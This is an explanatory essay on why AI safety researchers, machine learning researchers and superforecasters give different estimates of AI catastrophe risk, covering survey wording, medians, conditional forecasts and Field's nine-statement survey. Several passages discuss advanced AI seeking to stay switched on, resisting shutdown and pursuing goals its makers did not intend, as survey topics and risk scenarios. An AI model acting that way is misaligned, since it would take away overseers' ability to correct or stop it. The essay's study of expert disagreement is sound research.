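# Comparing AI safety researchers, machine learning researchers and superforecasters to find assumptions held by only one group

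## The three groups and the questions they share

Forecasts about the dangers of artificial intelligence come mostly from three groups: researchers who work on making AI safe, researchers who build or study AI systems, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The groups often give very different answers to the same question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a contest in which participants estimated, among other things, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

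A gap that large could have several causes. The one that interests researchers most is that a group may have taken something for granted. People seldom argue about a premise they share. If everyone at a conference believes that very capable machines will pursue their own goals, speakers will debate how to shape those goals, not whether they will exist. An outsider who doubts the premise will reach a different estimate, and asking why may reveal the premise. A group-specific premise is a belief or rule of reasoning that most of one group relies on and most of another group does not.

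The same thing happens when people value houses. Three estate agents price a riverside house at about $400,000, each by looking at recent sales on the street, while an insurance surveyor puts it at $300,000. The figures alone don't show why they differ. The surveyor may know that a new flood map will deter lenders. In that case, the agents share an assumption that past sales are a guide to the next one, and they would not have found it by talking to each other. Or the surveyor may have estimated the cost of rebuilding the house, as insurers do, and so was answering a different question from the agents.

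### Who the groups are

Safety researchers try to reduce the risks from advanced AI, above all the risk that people lose control of it. Some design tests for dangerous abilities, while others look for ways to supervise systthat outperform their supervisors. They can claim expertise because they have studied the danger itself. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people in AI how well they knew various concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different aims would tend to seek the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The idea is standard in safety research, but 63% of respondents had at most heard the name. The safety researchers in the sample knew such ideas better than the other respondents did, but were less familiar with the harder parts of machine learning.

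AI safety researchers' estimates of the risk may be high because of selection. Few people take up the work unless they already think the risk is serious, so a high estimate may be why someone joined the group rather than something they learned there.

Nobody keeps a register of safety researchers, so studies find them through the field's own networks. Field found most of the safety researchers he surveyed by emailing participants in ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship. They made up 9.3% of his sample, about ten people at most. For a debate in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute took names from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and from the wider effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

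Machine learning researchers build AI systems or study how they work, and may have no interest in safety. They are easier to find because they publish. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in the autumn of 2023 to researchers who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that the invitation went to around 20,000 people and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The organizers did not mention risk, so that researchers worried about it would have no special reason to reply.

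These respondents know the technology and have watched it advance firsthand. Grace and colleagues cautioned that the respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

Superforecasters are identified instead by how well their probabilities matched what happened. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, gave the name to roughly the top 2% of its forecasters each year when it competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the US government in the 2010s. Most of the questions concerned geopolitics and economics. Superforecasters need not know much about neural networks; they claim that their way of weighing evidence works, at least on questions where someone eventually learns the answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organizers credit them with accuracy over "short time horizons", meaning up to about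 two years, whereas the extinction question covered 78 years. Hadshar also notes that there is little evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical subjects such as AI.

### One label, several kinds of expert

The groups overlap. A safety researcher with a paper at one of the big machine learning conferences is in the survey pool of Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts gives 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who are safety researchers, because that is the share who said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A superforecaster may also work in AI.

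"AI expert" is an even looser term, and two studies have applied it to different professions. Field counted as an expert anyone with a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or one peer-reviewed paper, and two-thirds of his respondents were academics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated AI risks, required two years of professional work on AI risk or three substantive works on it, and nearly all of the experts met the first requirement.

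The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had mixed backgrounds. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited applications from people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could commit three hours a week for three or four months, for $2,000 to $10,000. Analysts then sorted the applicants by publications and work history. They chose 80 experts on various dangers, from well-published laboratory researchers to think-tank staff who study existential risk in general, and classed 32 of them as AI experts. The 3% figure therefore can't be attributed to safety researchers alone or to machine learning researchers alone. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which covers forecasts of AI spending and progress, "XPT expert" also includes specialists from outside AI, because too few AI experts had answered those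 questions.

The label "forecaster" has the same problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions from people who were, roughly, junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction, which is very different from the typical superforecaster's view.

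### Medians, conditions and base rates

Most of the figures in these comparisons are medians, meaning the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The median can differ greatly from the average. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 machine learning researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similar, the median was 5% and the average was 16.2%, because a minority's very high answers raised the average.

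A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute offers an example from its 2023 debate. A worried forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and has in mind some reassuring development with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%. If it does not, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

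0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Two people can therefore agree on both conditional estimates and still disagree on the overall estimate, if they differ on how likely the reassuring development is. This disagreement is easier to work on because in a few years both will see whether the development happened.

A base rate is how often events of some kind have happened in the past. If one house in a hundred on a flood plain floods in a typical year, the base rate is 1%, and a forecaster would start there before asking what is special about a particular house. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count, so the starting estimate depends on which past events a forecaster treats as similar. One forecaster may count feared technologies that turned out to be manageable, while another counts species that died out after humans arrived.

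### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

People often use these words loosely, but the studies attach numbers to them.

| Outcome | What counts | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (2022 tournament) | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Hadshar |
| AI extinction (2022 tournament) | AI causes human extinction or a population below 5,000 | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Hadshar |
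| Existential catastrophe (2023 debate) | Extinction; or, for at least a million years, a world economy below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or a population below 1 million | Beginning before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Extinction or disempowerment (2023 survey) | Human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No deadline in two versions, 100 years in a third | Grace and colleagues |

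The differences affect which outcomes count. Suppose AI reduces humanity to 4,000 people, whose descendants rebuild over a few thousand years. That is AI extinction under the 2022 rules but not an existential catastrophe under the 2023 rules. If AI instead leaves 900,000 survivors who never recover, the outcome meets only the 2023 definition. If everyone survives in reasonable comfort but machines make all the decisions permanently, neither FRI definition covers it, although the survey's "disempowerment" arguably does.

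Changing the outcome being forecast can change an estimate more than changing the group of forecasters. The AI experts who gave extinction a 3% chance gave catastrophe a 12% chance. Hadshar makes a related point about the well-known 10% estimate for AI in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). That estimate is for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120, a broader outcome with a later deadline, so it is not directly comparable with the tournament's.

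### What makes two questions identical

Two groups have answered the same question only if the wording, definitions, dates, answer format and material they read beforehand all match. Few comparisons meet all five conditions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people attending a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on a book by Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The organizers adapted the extinction question from Grace and colleagues and list what they changed. Before the talk, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range, against 5% for the machine learning researchers. But the organizers told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which made the answer a conditional probability. They also offered seven ranges to choose from, where the original had a blank box. The Harvard survey took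 place more than two years after the original, and its respondents had chosen to attend a talk on that book. The audience surely accounts for some of the tenfold gap, but with so many differences between the surveys, nobody can say how much.

Small changes in wording can affect answers even within one group. Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen respondents different versions of their question. The median answer was 5% when the question was about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, and 10% when it was about humans' inability to control advanced AI causing the same thing. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so logically the second median should not be higher than the first.

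Definitions can change between two questionnaires from the same organizers. In the 2022 tournament, the organizers asked whether AI would cause extinction or cut the population below 5,000. In a follow-up survey, they asked some of the same people to assume that human-level AI had arrived by 2070 and then give the probability of "human extinction". Hadshar points out that the definitions differ. The follow-up dropped both the 5,000 threshold and the requirement that AI be the cause.

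Both the deadline in a question and the date people answer it affect comparisons between forecasts. Machine learning researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. XPT forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so differences between their answers and those in a late 2023 survey could reflect timing as well as differences between the groups.

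The form of the answer can matter as much. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which such machines would have a 50% chance of existing, and the result was 17 years away. They asked the other half for the probability that the machines would exist by certain fixed years, and the 50% point was 34 years away. The form can also change what a number means. In the report behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts predicted that 23% of their fellow panelists would later say that AI progress by 2030 had been rapid. The wording made this look like a 23% probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers objected.

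Finally, the groups differed in how much they read before answering. A survey respondent spends perhaps 15 minutes on the questions. Tournament forecasters had months, teammates to argue with, and background notes listing earlier estimates of AI risk. Several of those estimates were exactly 5%, so forecasters who were unsure had a number they could give.

### How researchers have compared the groups

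Five kinds of study have compared the groups' answers. Surveys collect one-off answers from safety researchers and machine learning researchers. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put experts and superforecasters into teams and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk looked together for questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the tournament's experts and superforecasters on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Since 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeated rounds of questions.

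## What a gap between groups can show in principle

A gap between two groups' answers to the same question can suggest a hidden premise. Each person's answer depends on what she believes beforehand and how she reasons from there, so people who matched in both would give the same number. If the groups give different numbers, their prior beliefs or their reasoning must differ.

This establishes that there is a difference without locating it. Anyone who wants to blame a premise has to find that premise, or else rule out the other things that could have produced the gap. The main candidates are these:

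- The groups hold different premises, as the estate agents and the surveyor may have done.
- They have different information. Safety researchers may have read experiments that superforecasters have never heard of.
- They read the question differently. "Extinction" may mean the death of every last person to one group and the end of civilization to the other.
- They use small probabilities differently. People who consider an event almost impossible may write 1%, 0.1% or 0.0001% without caring much which.
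- They face different incentives. Nobody will be around to reward an accurate forecast of extinction, but a high or low figure can please colleagues, funders or employers today.
- Different kinds of people joined. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, compared worried experts with skeptical superforecasters, and acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of someone's view of the risk from that of forecasting skill or professional training.

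Small probabilities are hard to estimate and to average. In the 2023 debate described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, one skeptic estimated the risk step by step and got about a hundredth of the figure they had given directly. The skeptic said the direct figure was higher partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. Careless answers also distort averages near the ends of the scale. A person who believes 0.1% can err upward by ten percentage points but has almost no room to err downward, so random error pushes the average toward 50%. According to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, random error does not shift the median this way, which is one reason to compare medians.

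### Whether the question works alike in both groups

Survey methodologists have a test for whether groups use a set of questions in the same way. They call the property measurement invariance. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, discuss it for surveys that use several questions to get at something researchers can't observe directly, such as a person's values or attitudes. The usual model treats each answer as a sum:

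answer = intercept + loading × underlying attitude + random error

The loading is how strongly the answer moves with the attitude. The intercept is the answer to expect from someone whose attitude is average.

Suppose two groups answer five questions meant to measure worry about AI, each on a scale from 1 to 7. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out three levels of invariance, which researchers check in order. Configural invariance holds if the same questions capture worry in both groups. Metric invariance holds if the loadings also match, so that a given rise in worry moves each answer by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can then compare how worry relates to other things, such as age. To compare how worried the groups are, they also need scalar invariance, which requires matching intercepts.

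Different intercepts can produce a gap by themselves. If safety researchers have an intercept of 4 and machine learning researchers 3, perhaps because "serious risk" is everyday vocabulary in safety work, equally worried people in the two groups will answer one point apart. Under scalar invariance, people with the same underlying attitude do not answer systematically higher or lower depending on their group, as *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* explains for life satisfaction.

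Real questionnaires often lack full scalar invariance. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support*, for example, did not find it when comparing how parents and their teenage children answered the same items about the parents' behavior. The researchers therefore let some intercepts differ between parents and children and relied on the remaining items for the comparison. For one of the two traits, only two items kept matching intercepts, the minimum the researchers considered necessary.

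That kind of correction requires other questions about the same belief. Each estimate of extinction risk comes from a single question, and one answer per person can't separate a difference in what the groups believe from a difference in how they interpret and answer it. Organizers can vary the wording, as the 2023 survey of machine learning researchers did, or ask people to explain their answers. Both help, but neither can establish scalar invariance.

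### What discussion should do to a gap

If two groups differ only in their information, talking should bring their views together. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a strong version of this for two people. If they have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, their posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability a person gives an event before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

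Aumann illustrates the result with a coin that may be biased. Two people consider every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. They tell each other only these numbers, but each can work out from them what the other saw, so both move to 1/2.

The case is harder if neither person knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Three heads in four tosses also lead to an estimate of 2/3, so neither can tell from the other's estimate how much evidence it is based on, and each may at first give more weight to their own tosses. But Aumann's result implies that if they keep announcing their revised estimates, the estimates will eventually be equal.

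Knowing each other's estimates is not enough to make two people agree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely cases and an event that happens in cases 1 and 4. Suppose case 1 is true. One person, Anna, learns that it is case 1 or 2, so she gives the event a probability of 1/2. The other, Ben, learns only that it is not case 4, so he gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but they can still disagree because the estimates are not common knowledge. For all Ben knows, it is case 3, and then Anna could not be sure of his number. If Ben announces his 1/3, everyone can rule out case 4. When Anna then repeats her 1/2, Ben can also rule out case 3, because in that case she would now have said 0, so he moves to 1/2.

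So when people keep disagreeing openly, at least one of the conditions has failed. They may have started from different priors, they may distrust each other's estimates, or somebody may be reasoning badly. Different priors matter most here, because a prior is a premise that did not come from the evidence under discussion. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson drew a harsher conclusion in a passage reproduced by Econlib, writing that, according to well-known theory, "honest disagreement is impossible" among people who know each other's opinions and would believe the same thing given the same information.

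Many disagreements in the AI comparisons persisted despite discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did not materially change either side's views. In the 2023 debate, the two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so they probably didn't disagree simply because they were unaware of those arguments.

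It is doubtful how much the theorem implies about such people, because equal priors are a large assumption. Aumann traces it to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann observed that people who respect each other still disagree strongly. He thought this might count against Harsanyi's view, but not conclusively, because people may suspect each other of systematic biases. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may also disregard information they find unpleasant.

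The proof also requires each person to revise beliefs by the rules of probability, to know that the other does the same, and to know what kinds of evidence both might have received. Tournament forecasters know far less, since they see only a teammate's number and perhaps a paragraph of reasons. One skeptic in the 2023 debate did treat other people's estimates as evidence, as the theorem implies one should, and doubled an estimate simply because most others were higher. The result was 0.02%, while the concerned group's median was 20%. Someone who regarded the other side as equally reliable and as starting from the same priors would have moved further. But we can't tell from the number alone whether the skeptic doubted the concerned group's judgment or held a different premise.

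### Finding the premise that differs

It helps to know which kind of premise to look for. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a set of language models to identify the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted them into definitions, current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, and values. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left roughly 40% of definitions and values unstated, but less than 10% of factual claims.

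They then paired optimists and pessimists about existential risk and looked for incompatible premises. Many of these disagreements followed from others, so the researchers separated out the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. One pair was Yann LeCun, a machine learning researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled in the long run. They disagreed on seven points, but four came from a single forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Across all the pairs, beliefs about cause and effect made up 40% of root disagreements and forecasts made up 26%. Claims about current facts made up only 19%, although they were 39% of the premises in those arguments.

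This suggests that a researcher comparing the groups should first ask about forecasts and causes. However, podcast guests are not a sample of the three groups. The models also inferred unstated premises by assuming that each speaker argued coherently, and any premise they did not infer would be missing from the results.

Conditional questions do the same job with numbers. Let U be the outcome under dispute, such as an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, and let C be something that might happen on the way. The weighted average that gave the worried forecaster her 25% holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, and its general form is

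P(U) = P(U|C) × P(C) + P(U|not C) × P(not C)

where P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens. Take C to be the arrival by 2070 of AI that outperforms people at nearly every task, and assume for now that there is no risk without it, so that the last term is zero. Group A puts the risk at 20% and group B at 1%. There is more than one way to get B's figure:

| | Chance of C | Chance of U if C happens | Chance of U |
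|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Group B, doubting that such AI will arrive | 4% | 25% | 1% |
| Group B, doubting that it would be so dangerous | 80% | 1.25% | 1% |

The headline gap is 19 percentage points in both cases. If such AI arrives, a group B that had doubted its arrival will raise its estimate to 25% and agree with A. A group B that had doubted the danger will raise its estimate only to 1.25%, and the gap will grow to almost 24 points. Tests of AI progress could therefore settle a dispute about arrival but would do little to settle one about danger.

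The assumption that there is no risk without C is usually false. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) derives an estimate above 10% for a catastrophe by 2070 from a chain of premises, and notes that such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. An estimate built only from the chain is therefore a lower bound. Including the risk without C matters most for people who doubt C. If both groups gave U a 5% chance without C, group A's total would rise only from 20% to 21%, but the total for group B, which doubts C, would rise from 1% to 5.8%.

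Carlsmith also noted a worry that assigning probabilities to the steps of a long argument introduces its own biases. For example, someone who is nearly sure of each of six steps, but writes 80% for each out of modesty, ends up with a combined probability of about 26%.

Groups can also differ in P(U|C) because they imagine C differently. If the question is about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture one that defies powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture an incident that barely meets the wording. People can also interpret a conditional question in two ways, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. They may estimate what C would cause, or what the world is probably like if C has happened. For example, new AI regulations might reduce the risk, but learning that a government had passed them might mean that AI had become alarming enough to need them.

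People may divide the problem up differently. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) gives the example of one person who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" across every crisis, and another who judges the government's effectiveness in each crisis separately. Two questions that look redundant to the first person are both essential to the second. Molly suggests having each person forecast on the other's questions instead of imposing one set on both.

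### Why group medians need not add up

The formula applies to one person's probabilities. It can fail badly for the medians of a group, even when every member is consistent. Here are three people who all see no risk without C:

| | Chance of C | Chance of U if C happens | Chance of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second member | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Third member | 10% | 90% | 9% |
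| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Anyone who multiplied the first two medians would expect 25%. Averages don't solve the problem: they come to 50%, 50% and about 14%.

In the 2023 debate, a group's median forecasts were not always consistent with each other. On a question about evidence of misaligned AI by 2030, the concerned group's medians were a 40% chance that the evidence would appear, a 20% risk of catastrophe if it did and a 12% risk if it did not. Those figures imply an overall risk of about 15%, but the group's median estimate was 25% at the start of the project and 20% at the end. In another survey, participants divided the future into 11 outcomes that could not overlap. The concerned group's medians add up to 91.5% and the skeptical group's to about 78%, although a few missing answers may explain part of the shortfall from 100%.

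Individuals' forecasts were far more consistent. The organizers collected 647 sets of forecasts on possible cruxes and discarded only 13, because the numbers contradicted each other or implied an implausible probability of 0% or 100%. It therefore makes sense to apply the formula to each person and summarize afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues did this when they measured how informative their questions were, and warned that group averages sometimes give quite different results.

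### Three limits on the inference

Even if a comparison rules out every rival cause and finds the premise behind the gap, it can't show which group is wrong, because the argument so far would be the same if groups A and B swapped labels. The estate agents are overpricing the house if the new flood map is real, but the surveyor is out of date if the council withdrew the map last year. Koçak and colleagues don't try to judge whether the premises they extracted are sound. A premise isn't suspect just because only one group holds it, since people who have studied a subject for years ought to know some things that others don't.

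A premise that every group shares produces no gap between them. If two groups both put the chance of C at 90% when they should have said 45%, both their risk estimates will be twice as high as they should be (again assuming no risk without C), but the ratio between them won't change. In the 2023 debate, both sides expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% in the skeptical group and 88% in the concerned group. If that expectation is mistaken, comparing the two sides won't reveal it. Organizers would need to add a third group that doubts it, or wait to see what happens.

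Two groups can also give the same answer while disagreeing about the premises, because differences in one premise can offset differences in another. One group may think C has a 50% chance and would lead to catastrophe 4% of the time, while another thinks C has a 4% chance and would lead to catastrophe 50% of the time, so both arrive at 2%. Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar when they asked about a broad range of harms from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The medians implied a 40% chance for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. But the concerned group gave a 35% chance that the harm would come before 2100, against 7.6% for the skeptics, who considered the centuries after 2200 the most dangerous period.

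## Surveys of safety researchers and machine learning researchers

Few surveys have asked safety researchers and machine learning researchers the same questions. Most have covered only one group, leaving readers to compare results from separate surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an early exception, a survey from 2012 and 2013 that covered several kinds of AI expert. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% for people in ordinary technical research. The first group is only a rough stand-in for today's safety researchers.

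### Probabilities from one group at a time

AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, it still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". In each of the first three rounds, the median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

Grace and colleagues found that the wording of the 2023 extinction question affected both the median answer and the share of high answers. When the question was about "future AI advances" in general, 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. That share was 51% when the question was about people's inability to control AI, and 41% when it covered only the next 100 years. The 100-year limit did not change the median, which stayed at 5%.

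Only 38% of respondents gave 10% or more to an "extremely bad" outcome, although they were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, which ought to raise the risk. The answer format probably explains the lower figure. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so they could raise the probability of an extremely bad outcome only by lowering that of another.

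One participant, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the organizers invited speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. This is a fair complaint about how to interpret the estimates, but more detail would not necessarily have lowered them. The question about losing control of AI was the only version that included a mechanism, and it had the highest median, 10%.

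Questions about timing were even more sensitive to wording. The forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they did not reach 50% for machines being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly 70 years.

Safety researchers' estimates from around the same time come from two small surveys. In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organization, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at six organizations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. The first question asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely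 the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively. On the second question, one respondent answered 2% and another 96%.

For the other survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) contacted 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the median respondent gave these a combined 50%. The rest went to war, deliberate misuse and scenarios that weren't on the list. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, so safety researchers who agree that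 the risk is high may have very different dangers in mind. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

One of the organizers later reported that the median estimate of the catastrophe itself was 10% in the 2020 survey, compared with 30% in the 2021 survey, although the 2020 definition was broader in that it included misuse. The mix of respondents may account for part of the difference. About 19% of those who named an employer in 2021 worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff gave especially high estimates, compared with 2% in 2020. The form of the question may have mattered too. In 2020 people chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, whereas in 2021 they wrote in their own number.

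| Who answered | What they gave a probability for | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 | An extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 5% |
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 | People's inability to control AI causes it | 10% |
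| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | An existential catastrophe due to AI, including through misuse or war | 10% |
| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | A drastically less valuable future because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended | 30% |

No question in the table was put to both groups, so the gap between them depends on which questions are compared. It is sixfold between the 30% and a 5% figure, but there is no gap between the two 10% figures. The outcomes also differ, since the 2021 wording could cover a future in which humanity survives but loses most of what it might have achieved.

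### Nine statements for both groups

Field asked both groups the same questions, about premises as well as the conclusion. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for all of them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, then asked them to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

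The statements came from interviews that Vael Gates conducted in 2022 with around 100 AI experts. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked the experts what they thought of them. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used a language model to pick out the main objections and replies, and reworded the top nine. This method would leave out any premise that none of the interviewees thought to challenge.

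| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
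| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The means in the safety column probably come from seven people. Field does not give the number, but every mean is a multiple of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7). The industry means are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests 14 people. His percentages for each profession also fit 8 safety researchers and 14 industry staff out of 86 people, so one safety researcher may have skipped the statements. These counts are all inferred from rounded figures.

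With seven people, one respondent switching from 1 to 5 would move the mean by 0.57. Judging by how much answers varied across the whole sample, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.4 or 0.5 between the safety researchers and the academics. The gaps on self-preservation drives, on AIs as tools and on whether safety work wastes time are about that size or smaller. The gaps on overstated risks and on turning AIs off are more than 1.6 points, which is hard to explain by chance.

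A bigger problem is that most of the safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship, so they had probably read much of the same material and discussed it together. Their agreement may reflect the fellowship rather than safety researchers in general.

### Which premise divides them

The widest gap is on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, but that statement is the conclusion of the dispute and doesn't explain how people reached it. The second-widest gap is on a premise, the statement about turning AIs off. If there were seven safety researchers, their ratings of this statement add up to 9, so none of them can have rated it above the neutral 3, which means none agreed with it. The academics' mean was close to 3, and this statement had the widest spread of answers across the whole sample.

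The safety researchers seem to assume that people may be unable to shut down a badly behaved AI, but the evidence doesn't quite show that this assumption is unique to them. Only 35% of all respondents agreed that we can always turn AIs off, so many of the academics must have been neutral or doubtful.

All three professions leaned slightly towards agreeing that machines will develop self-preservation drives, and the gap between them was small. If the answers mean what they appear to mean, the groups disagree instead about whether an AI that "wants" to keep running could stop people from switching it off.

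That reading calls for caution. The full statement says that the drives will "spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". An academic could agree while believing that no such AI will exist for centuries. A safety researcher who thinks the drives would come from training could decline to agree because of the word "spontaneously". The industry respondents also leaned towards agreeing that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, which is hard to reconcile with self-preservation drives. They may have had nearer-term systems in mind for one statement than for the other, or some people may tend to agree with any statement they are given.

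Two more of the wide gaps concern whether AGI is coming. The safety researchers leaned towards thinking existing methods can produce it, while the other two groups leaned against. The safety researchers were also much less inclined to call AGI too far away to worry about. In the conditional formula, they therefore differed from the academics on both the chance that the technology arrives and how dangerous it would be. Ratings from 1 to 5 can't be multiplied like probabilities, so we can't tell from the survey how much each difference contributes to the gap in overall concern.

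Field distinguishes two worldviews, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People who agreed with one of the tool statements tended to agree with the others, and to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted it soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. About two-thirds of the sample were academics, so these patterns must largely reflect disagreements among academics, and profession only roughly predicts which view someone holds.

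Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample of machine learning researchers. They summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many machine learning researchers apparently accept a central premise of safety research but don't think the work is urgent.

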